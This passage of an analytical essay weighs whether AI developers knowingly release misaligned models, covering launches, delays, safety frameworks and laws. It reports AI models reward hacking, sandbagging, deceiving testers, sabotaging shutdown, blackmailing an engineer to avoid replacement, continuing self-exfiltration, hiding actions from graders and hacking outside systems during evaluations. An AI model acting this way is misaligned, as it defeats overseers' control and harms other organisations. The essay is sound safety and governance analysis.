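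OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, about six weeks after it admitted its part in the attack. OpenAI said Astra had not been involved, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their leading models the same week. The timing suggests competitive pressure but does not prove that this pressure hurried OpenAI's decision.

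OpenAI had built a new test from the lessons of the attack. It gave models difficult or impossible tasks and measured how often they exceeded their permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra in none. A successful repair would produce this result, but METR's warning about o3 is a reason to check further, because a model that had learned to recognise such tests would score equally well. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to state that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should weigh the result against remaining failures and signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated.

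Astra provisionally counts as a repaired release because OpenAI saw a serious fault in related models, spent time and money on it, and measured a large improvement before releasing Astra.

### Poor behaviour and power-seeking

These cases differ greatly in how relevant they are to Carlsmith's argument. The Bing chatbot's threats were only talk, and it did not try to gain access or resources. GPT-4o's flattery might have harmed vulnerable people, but it did not give the model any more control. Both cases show how a company weighs a warning, but not how it would treat a system that was trying to gain power.

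Most of o3's cheating had little to do with power. Apollo's test with the computing credits comes closer to power-seeking, because the model took resources it had been told not to take and then deceived the administrator who asked about them. The amounts were trivial, though, and Apollo had designed the situation to tempt the model. Palisade Research, another group that tests AI systems, later found that o3 sometimes sabotaged attempts to shut it down, even when instructed to allow them. OpenAI could not have considered this finding when it released o3 in April.

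80,000 Hours similarly groups the Bing chatbot and the GPT-4o update with cases in which systems simply behaved badly in public, but lists o3's resistance to shutdown separately, as possible evidence of the instrumental goals that Carlsmith worried about. It describes incidents of the second kind as relatively minor. Its *Early warning signs that AI systems might seek power* adds that most of them happened in tests and did no harm.

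The attack on Hugging Face is the only one of these cases in which AI systems gained substantial unauthorised access outside a test. The agents collected credentials, took control of other people's computers and tried to falsify their records. They were only trying to pass an evaluation, but instrumental convergence applies to narrow goals too, so the case still falls within Carlsmith's argument.

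The developers mainly defend these releases by saying that the harms were small and fixable. This defence has some force, since Microsoft shortened its chats, OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, and both outside evaluators who examined o3 before its release thought a catastrophe unlikely. OpenAI also argues that some faults show up only when large numbers of people use a model. This is plausible for something like a change of tone and, if true, would make a rule against releasing any imperfect model self-defeating.

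But small harms are evidence mainly about the harm step, and not all the faults proved fixable. OpenAI fixed GPT-4o's flattery by returning to an older version, but it had no older version of its reasoning models that was free of reward hacking. More than a year after OpenAI released o3, a more elaborate form of reward hacking was a primary cause of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the prototype and found that the training had reinforced complex cheating, which became more frequent as the run went on.

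OpenAI did not use the defence for the July attack. It wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and called it a warning shot.

OpenAI accounts for four of the five cases in the table below, in part because it published so much about its own mistakes.

| Case | What the developer knew beforehand | Who knew | What it did | Classification | Power-seeking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chatbot, February 2023 | Earlier versions had insulted testers | Staff who were tuning the models; executives' knowledge unclear | Released a preview, then limited chats | Failed repair or knowing release | No |
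| o3, April 2025 | It cheated in about 1% of METR's attempts, and deceived people in some of Apollo's tests | OpenAI, which told the public at launch | Released it with the fault and disclosed the results | Knowing release | Slight, in tests designed to provoke it |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some expert testers felt that something was off | The people who approved the launch | Released it, then restored the old version within days | Unaware of the specific fault; knowing on a strict reading | No |
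| Hacking evaluations, July 2026 | Agents had communicated and reached the internet without permission | One internal team, but not the leaders who handled the July outage | Resumed the evaluations; after the attack, paused training and tightened controls | Unintentional deployment, after a missed warning | Yes, in pursuit of a test score |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Related models had attacked another company | The whole company and the public | Added safeguards, tested for the fault and released it | Repaired release, provisionally | None found in the test that OpenAI built after the attack |

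## When did developers delay, change or withhold AI systems?

Developers have also spent months testing a model before release, added safeguards they were not sure they needed, and kept a finished model from the public. These decisions may or may not be strong evidence against a high estimate of the chance that developers would deploy misaligned systems. That depends on whether the developers were worried about customers misusing the model or about what a misaligned model would do unprompted.

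Misuse and power-seeking need different remedies. If a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, its developer can remove most of the danger by withholding the model from outsiders or filtering their requests, while its own staff keep using it. Neither measure does much about a model like Carlsmith's office assistant, because honest staff can also leave an administrator's password where the model can find it. Misuse is also easier to test for, because testers can check whether a model is able to do something dangerous by getting it to try. To find out whether it would seek power, they have to guess which situations might lead it to do so.

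A delay over misuse is therefore weak evidence of how a developer would treat a misaligned model, but it shows that a company will sometimes give up time and revenue while its rivals carry on.

### Eight months before GPT-4

OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, after eight months of safety research, risk assessment and revision. It took this time partly because it worried that a race between developers would lower safety standards, spread bad habits and bring powerful AI sooner. It also recruited expert forecasters to predict how changes to the launch, including its timing, would affect that race.

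Some of the eight months before GPT-4's launch may not have been a delay. Every developer spends time testing and tuning a new model, and outsiders can't tell when OpenAI would have launched GPT-4 if it had been less careful. The public was also using the model before the launch. On launch day, Microsoft confirmed that its Bing chatbot, which had threatened users in February, was running on GPT-4.

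### Safeguards against weapons

In May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections than it had used for any earlier model. Its tests could not rule out that Opus 4 would give significant help to someone trying to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, so Anthropic applied the protections as a precaution and kept the option of removing them later.

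The new measures included more than 100 security controls to stop outsiders stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. For example, two people had to authorise access to the weights, and a cap on outgoing data made it harder to smuggle out such large files. Anthropic also added classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers for help with weapons. These classifiers needed a moderate amount of extra computing. When the company reran its biology prompts, the new safeguards blocked every harmful response.

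OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. In its *ChatGPT agent system card*, OpenAI treated the tool as having "High" biological and chemical capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the tool could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI trained the tool to refuse requests that might lead to a bioweapon and set up a system to flag suspicious ones for expert review.

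In both cases the developer accepted the downsides of acting before it had proof, but both companies were acting against misuse. Anthropic described its deployment measures as narrowly focused on weapons, and *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of OpenAI's safety claims, noted that OpenAI had said nothing about misalignment. In 2025, OpenAI acted when it only suspected that one model could help make weapons, but it released o3 after outside testers had caught it lying.

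### OpenAI's open-weight model

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI twice postponed its first open-weight model in years. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision. The first delay, in June, was unrelated to safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the researchers had done "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* (Tech.co, 2025).

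In July, about a week before the new launch date, Altman postponed it again to allow more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". He did not know how long this would take. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote, in a post quoted in BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. Aidan Clark, who led the research, said the model was excellent but OpenAI had to set a high standard for a release it could not undo, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). The delay lasted less than four weeks, and Willison was reviewing the models on 5 August.

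Altman did not name the high-risk areas, but he probably meant the misuse risks that OpenAI already tracked, such as weapons and hacking, because anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to drop its refusals.

His reason for waiting is also relevant to misalignment. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update within days because it still controlled the product. It could not recall open weights, and it took more care before releasing them. If developers in general are more careful with releases they cannot reverse, that is reassuring about the misaligned systems Carlsmith describes, some of which would be very hard to recall. But it helps only if developers can tell beforehand that a system will be hard to recall.

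### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave up much more in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to sell it to the public. Without human help, the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (security flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos* that a public release would have let anyone with a credit card obtain ways to break into nearly all the world's software. He noted that the last developer to initially keep a model from all public use was OpenAI, which did so with GPT-2 in 2019 out of general caution about a model that turned out to be harmless.

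Anthropic instead offered the model to organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws. The launch partners in its *Project Glasswing* included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software. Rob Wiblin, host of a podcast for 80,000 Hours, estimated that Anthropic was losing billions in revenue (*How scary is Claude Mythos?*, 2026).

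Anthropic stated that its safety framework had not required it to withhold the model. The decision is therefore better evidence that the company was willing to make a sacrifice, since it could have released the model without breaking a promise.

This case is poor evidence about misalignment, though the model did show signs of it. In one training episode, the model worked out how to hide its actions from the program grading it and left this reasoning out of its written notes, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model. Anthropic considered the final version "greatly improved" but did not think reckless and deceptive behaviour had disappeared. It also judged that Mythos Preview probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any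 model it had released, as the news site Transformer reported in *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. The model behaved better than its predecessors but could do more damage when it misbehaved.

Despite these findings, Anthropic's staff used the model heavily for coding and generating data while the public had no access, as Anthropic acknowledged in a separate risk assessment. This counts as deployment under Carlsmith's definition because the model was influencing real work. Anthropic's precaution specifically against misalignment was a 24-hour review before it gave staff wide access to an early version on 24 February. The review was the first of its kind at Anthropic and was meant to ensure that the model would not damage the company's own systems. The public had to wait much longer because of concerns about hacking.

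In April, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that Anthropic had announced no plans to release the model commercially. On 28 May the company said that "swift progress" on safeguards would let it sell models of similar ability within weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). On 9 June it launched a newer model in two forms. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that block risky work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5, with those safeguards lifted, went only to trusted partners (Anthropic). The public therefore waited about two months and got a restricted version. Anthropic took both models offline from 12 June to 1 July to comply with US export controls, so the suspension is not evidence of how cautious the company was.

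### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

The clearest case of a developer changing a model before release after testers warned of misalignment is Claude Opus 4. Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot, a copy of the model from partway through training. Apollo found that the snapshot strategically deceived people more than any other leading model it had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception when questioned.

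In some runs the snapshot set out to undermine its developers' intentions by trying to write self-spreading computer worms, forging legal documents, or leaving hidden notes for future copies of itself. It could also deliberately perform badly on a test if it learned that a high score would lead its developers to withdraw it. Apollo thought that none of the schemes would have worked and that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but it still concluded, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally".

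Apollo's tests pushed the model towards such conduct. In most of them, Apollo told it to pursue a goal "at any cost", and some included obviously artificial details, such as a firm called SocialMedia Co. Even so, Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2025) that its own staff had seen much the same behaviour, and called the increase since its previous model "highly concerning".

Anthropic traced most of the problem to early versions obeying harmful system prompts, the instructions that a customer gives a model before users talk to it. Some versions would plan terrorist attacks if the prompt told them to. Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out a set of training data meant to prevent this. It restored the data, retrained the model several times, and judged that the final version was about as cautious as earlier models.

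This did repair the fault that Anthropic had identified, but Anthropic was less thorough in checking whether the repair had fixed the scheming. It had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. Based on its own automated tests of similar scenarios, it believed that Opus 4 now behaved roughly like other models on the market. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* found it strange that Anthropic had not hired Apollo again for the final evaluation, but thought much worse of companies that neither admitted such risks nor did anything about them.

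Anthropic launched Opus 4 knowing that other faults remained. In one set of fictional scenarios, Opus 4 worked as a company's assistant and read emails revealing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. Even when the emails stated that the replacement shared its values, Opus 4 tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, a higher rate than earlier models. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. Given other options, the model strongly preferred ethical ways to argue against its replacement.

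Opus 4 also usually continued setting itself up outside Anthropic's control when told in a prompt that it had already copied itself out of the company's servers. Ordinary training had done little to discourage this, and Anthropic added a specific remedy only very late in training, so the behaviour was "still largely present in the final model". Anthropic released the model anyway because it rarely started escape attempts itself and because the company trusted its security to stop them.

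Opus 4 therefore fits two of the earlier categories. Anthropic fixed the model's tendency to obey harmful prompts, which explained most of what had alarmed Apollo. It knowingly released the model with a tendency, under unusual conditions, to blackmail people and to continue escapes already under way. Anthropic disclosed both faults and judged the model about as likely to misbehave overall as its predecessors.

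Apollo's advice was also easier for Anthropic to follow than it may seem, because the snapshot was unfinished and Anthropic could reject it without giving up the product. A warning about the final model, close to launch, would have put the company under much more pressure.

### The pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI came closer to such a situation on 7 August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical" ability in hacking, the highest level in its safety framework. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it would pause any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and continue the rest. Axios suggested in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that no leading lab had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking.

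OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of Astra's development as well as its release because people might use the model for attacks and because the model might launch one on its own. Unlike Anthropic with Mythos Preview, OpenAI also addressed the second risk within its own research clusters. It restarted its large reinforcement learning run on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements. It also introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it (OpenAI).

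Astra went on sale four weeks after the announcement. OpenAI limited access to businesses at first, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), and reserved the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

Anthropic disclosed a similar problem in July. Its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking evaluations, after the test set-up mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Mythos 5 kept concluding that it was in a simulation even after it found evidence that it was not (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Anthropic called this "motivated reasoning". In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, but it did not think that operational mistakes fully explained the incidents.

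Anthropic suspended outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models and briefly suspended its own. It also stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. By early September it had resumed most of this training, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

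Both companies delayed their most advanced work partly because their models had acted against instructions. An optimist about premise 4 should expect such delays, but the companies waited until models had broken into other organisations' systems. Nolan quotes Roon, a pseudonymous commentator on AI, who welcomed the pauses and hoped that next time companies would act "proactively", before they lost control.

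### Short, cheap and followed by release?

A pessimist can reply that these delays cost developers little and that every one ended in a release.

| Case | Danger that prompted it | Length of the delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2022–2023 | Several, including a race between developers | Eight months of testing; the true delay is unknown | Full release, after a preview through Bing |
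| Early Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Misalignment | None known | Release of a retrained model, with some faults left |
| Stricter safeguards for Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Misuse | None known | Release with safeguards |
| Open-weight model, July 2025 | Probably misuse | Less than four weeks | Full release |
| Mythos Preview, for the public, 2026 | Misuse | About two months | Release of a newer model with restrictions |
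| Mythos Preview, for Anthropic's staff, 2026 | Misalignment | 24 hours | Heavy use inside the company |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Misuse and misalignment | Four weeks from the announcement | Phased release |
| Some of Anthropic's training, 2026 | Misalignment and weak security | Several weeks | Most of it resumed |

The delays were short, apart from the one before GPT-4, but not all were cheap. If Wiblin is right about the lost revenue, withholding Mythos Preview was a much greater sacrifice than Carlsmith's picture of competition would suggest. The companies have published little that would let outsiders check such costs. OpenAI wrote that its new security measures had incurred "great cost" and that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers, but gave no dollar total. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack had probably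 cost $4 million to $15 million. That is a small sum for a company preparing to go public at a valuation of around $1 trillion.

A developer that finds a fault, repairs it and then releases the model has done what it should, so a release after a delay supports the pessimists' view less than they think. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, made this point about the summer's pauses, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She argued that what matters is whether companies give themselves enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, however long the delay.

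By that measure, the problem is that developers set their own standard and decided when they had met it. Anthropic used its own tests to judge Opus 4 after outsiders had raised the alarm, and OpenAI built the test that Astra passed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI safety standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but "ad hoc", and that outsiders need to be able to predict and verify them.

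Every developer in the table also found a remedy it considered adequate within weeks or months. Carlsmith's premise 4 is that aligned systems would be much harder to build than misaligned ones, so a better test would be a case in which remedies keep failing while a rival gets ahead. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that the length of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment. No public case shows what a developer does when market pressure is strong and alignment is hard to verify.

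### Has a developer cancelled a model because it was misaligned?

No developer is known to have cancelled a planned product because of misalignment. OpenAI came closest when it deactivated the research prototype that did most of the damage in the attack on Hugging Face, but it did so only after the attack and had never intended to sell the prototype.

Anthropic has kept at least two models from general sale, but neither seems to have been withheld because of misalignment. The company called them Model 1 and Model 2 in its August 2026 risk report. Model 1 resembled Mythos 5, and Anthropic expected little use of it even among its own staff, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory models it routinely trains without intending to release them, according to *Anthropic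 sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Anthropic used Model 2 heavily inside the company for coding and other autonomous work. In the same risk report, it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents. It was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in what the models could do. Model 2 would be deployed under Carlsmith's definition, even though a count of public releases would list it as withheld.

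Companies may have dropped other models without announcing it. Altman said in August that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", as Axios reported. Outsiders do not know how many of them OpenAI will retrain, release or abandon.

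## Did developers keep their own safety rules under competition?

Developers set their own safety standards and decide when they have met them, so it matters whether they commit in advance. A company that promises to stop at a certain point, and does so with a rival close behind, has resisted the competitive pressure Carlsmith described. He expected that pressure to grow with the number of developers, and left open whether regulation, lawsuits and customers would set a minimum standard for AI.

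### What the developers promised

A safety framework consists mostly of if-then promises. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy, as Anthropic (2026) has since described it, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels, defined the lower levels in detail, and left level 4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about such models. In a passage that PC Gamer quotes, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models improved faster than its safeguards.

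OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which rated models from "low" to "critical" on hacking, weapons, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated "medium" or lower with its safeguards on, and could develop it further only if it rated "high" or lower.

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and to say which risks they would consider intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that threshold. Two signatories, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no framework more than a year after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), and the commitments contain no penalty for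 failing to publish one.

Nearly all the thresholds in these frameworks concern what a model can do, so evidence of deception does not trigger anything by itself, as OpenAI's release of o3 showed. Focusing on capabilities makes sense up to a point, because a model too weak to cause a disaster is safe whatever its objectives are.

The rules most closely related to power-seeking became looser. Anthropic's first policy required stricter safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024, the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" for further tests. It also introduced a threshold for models that could do AI research, and later required an affirmative case about misalignment for any model that crossed it. Under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks model capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, hacking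 and AI self-improvement. It moved autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests and the undermining of safeguards to a list of research topics, which do not trigger the same requirements.

### What they did

In 2023 the White House persuaded seven companies, and later nine more, to make eight voluntary commitments on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these down into 30 yes-or-no questions. They gave a company a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what it promised.

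The sixteen companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

These scores measure what outsiders can confirm, which may be much less than what the companies did. Most of the commitments did not include a promise to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Some of the eleven companies that scored zero, such as Adobe and Salesforce, do not mainly build models. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date. Even a high score does not show that the commitments changed a company's behaviour, because it might have done the same things anyway.

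Public reporting is easier to check, since a missing document is plainly missing. The 2023 commitments covered reports on significant new models, and in 2025 three developers published them late or not at all:

| Model | What happened | The developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google opened it to the public in late March 2025 and published a model card, its version of a system card, about three weeks later | The first release was experimental |
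| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | OpenAI released it in April 2025 without a system card | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | xAI released it in July 2025 and published a model card in August | An adviser said xAI had tested it for dangerous abilities, but outsiders had no results to check |

OpenAI's explanation is the most plausible of these, because two days later it released o3, a more capable reasoning model, with a full system card. Google's is weaker, since anyone could use the "experimental" model. Grok 4 is the clearest lapse, because it was xAI's strongest model. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for it. None of this proves the models were unsafe, but a late card can make it look as if a developer didn't know about a model's problems at release when it did.

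Developers also disclosed less about their models in general. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they revealed about matters such as training data, computing and the effects of their products. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes in method, since the researchers rewrote many of the questions and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But the scores of six companies included in both years also fell: Amazon by 2 points, Anthropic by 5, Google by 6, OpenAI by 14, Meta by 29 and Mistral by 37.

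IBM scored 95 on the index, which suggests that the business does not require secrecy. However, IBM sells mainly to other companies and does not compete to build the most powerful model. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big developers want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one.

### Less time and less computing

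In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its most powerful models, down from months. Some testers had less than a week with o3. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the process. The newspaper's anonymous sources attributed the change to competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, and that it tested models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. OpenAI updated its safety framework shortly after these reports, according to The Decoder.

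Some testers had more time, including METR, which had 15 days with o3. OpenAI's reply is also reasonable up to a point, because automated tests do work faster than people. But later that month, the flattering GPT-4o update passed its automated tests even though it had made some human testers uneasy. Faster tests don't make up for a shorter testing period when nobody knows what fault to look for, and Carlsmith's argument is mostly about faults of that kind.

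OpenAI also did not keep a promise about alignment research. In July 2023 it created a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had at times struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

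Fortune reported the same month that the team had never received anything close to 20%, and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for more. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do, and said it was committed to doing it. In principle OpenAI had three more years to provide the computing power, but it had disbanded the team that was supposed to use it. This case bears more directly on Carlsmith's argument about competition than the missing system cards do, because OpenAI had to divide a scarce resource between alignment and making its systems more capable.

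### Changing the rules

A company can avoid breaking a rule by changing it first. Anthropic has published nine versions of its safety policy, though many of the changes were minor or sensible. The first-year lapses listed in Anthropic (2026) are also small. For example, the company ran one set of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some of its tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the testing interval to six months so that its staff would not have to rush.

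Other revisions came at more awkward times. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. On 14 May it decided that Level 3 security need not protect model weights from sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied Level 3. Anthropic argued reasonably that few employees could steal the weights and that the weapons risk came mainly from the model's many users, but it had eased the requirement just before it first had to meet it.

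The most important revisions concern rivals. Anthropic's 2023 policy already allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI recklessly. In October 2024 it added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, saying "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and of another change, which made testing for disinformation voluntary.

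OpenAI attached four conditions to its clause. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The announcement would let outsiders see when OpenAI had used the clause.

The condition about overall risk is easiest to meet when the world is already in danger, which makes it less protective than it sounds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless rival has raised the chance of a catastrophe to 10%, and that each further release adds half a percentage point. Each developer can say that its own release makes no meaningful difference, but ten releases would add five points. Carlsmith described this build-up of small risks.

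### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when it rewrote its policy and removed the general commitment to pause. It now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On the industry's part of the list, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following its own recommendations. The version that took effect in July contains narrower promises, which depend on what competitors do:

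| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | To delay until its own safety measures match theirs |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
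| A competitor with weak safeguards is close behind or ahead | No commitment to delay |

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard, roughly a model that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too. But the last row describes the case Carlsmith worried about, and there Anthropic leaves the decision to its own judgement at the time.

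Anthropic's reasoning follows the logic of a stag hunt, in that it is willing to hold back if the other developers do. It argues that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. But every developer can adopt this position, and if they all wait for proof of the others' restraint, none of them will stop. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", though it considered that situation likely enough to prepare for.

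Anthropic gives further reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, because its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not confidently say they were safe, but the evidence was not strong enough to show that they were dangerous. Longer laboratory studies finished only after newer models had come out. Governments had also done less than the company had hoped, and one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards that future models would need. Anthropic cites a RAND report, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

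Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some concluded that such promises are worthless. Anthropic can reply that it had always called the policy a living document, and that it announced and explained the change. It had also followed the old rule when that rule first applied, by putting Level 3 safeguards in place for Opus 4. But the company says those safeguards came at a reasonable cost. Because it withdrew the commitment to pause before keeping it could become difficult, nobody knows whether that commitment would have held under pressure.

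Anthropic did not immediately become less careful after dropping the promise. Six weeks after the rewrite, it withheld Mythos Preview from the public, although its policy did not require this. OpenAI paused important training runs in the summer of 2026 with its rival clause still in place. Written rules, whether strict or loose, have therefore been an unreliable guide to conduct. Firm rules would still give some assurance about decisions a company has not yet had to make.

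### Pressure from outside

As the companies' promises weakened, governments began to write parts of them into law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic considers this influence on legislation one of the successes of its original policy.

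The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Every developer must provide documentation, and the makers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can enforce these duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Signatories must always assess four risks, including loss of control, and agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable, using criteria they draft themselves. Meta refused to sign the code.

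California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models before release, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If they make a significant change to the framework, they must publish their reasons within 30 days. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation.

SB 53 covers misalignment. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. They must also assess the risks of models they use only internally. But the law sets no minimum level of safety for models and gives the state no power to block a release. A developer can weaken its own safety framework if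 it explains why. Anthropic complies through a document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so California does not necessarily enforce the promises in that policy.

The federal government has preferred voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that allows federal agencies to examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. Newsday reported that he had postponed an earlier signing ceremony because he feared a similar policy would reduce America's technological lead. Competition between countries can therefore weaken a government's rules, much as competition between companies weakens theirs.

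On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI of all kinds. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check it again, and give a committee of independent board members oversight of the whole system.

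The accord deals with misalignment more directly than SB 53 does. The companies must monitor their models' alignment as well as capabilities, both during training and after release, and ensure that the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments.

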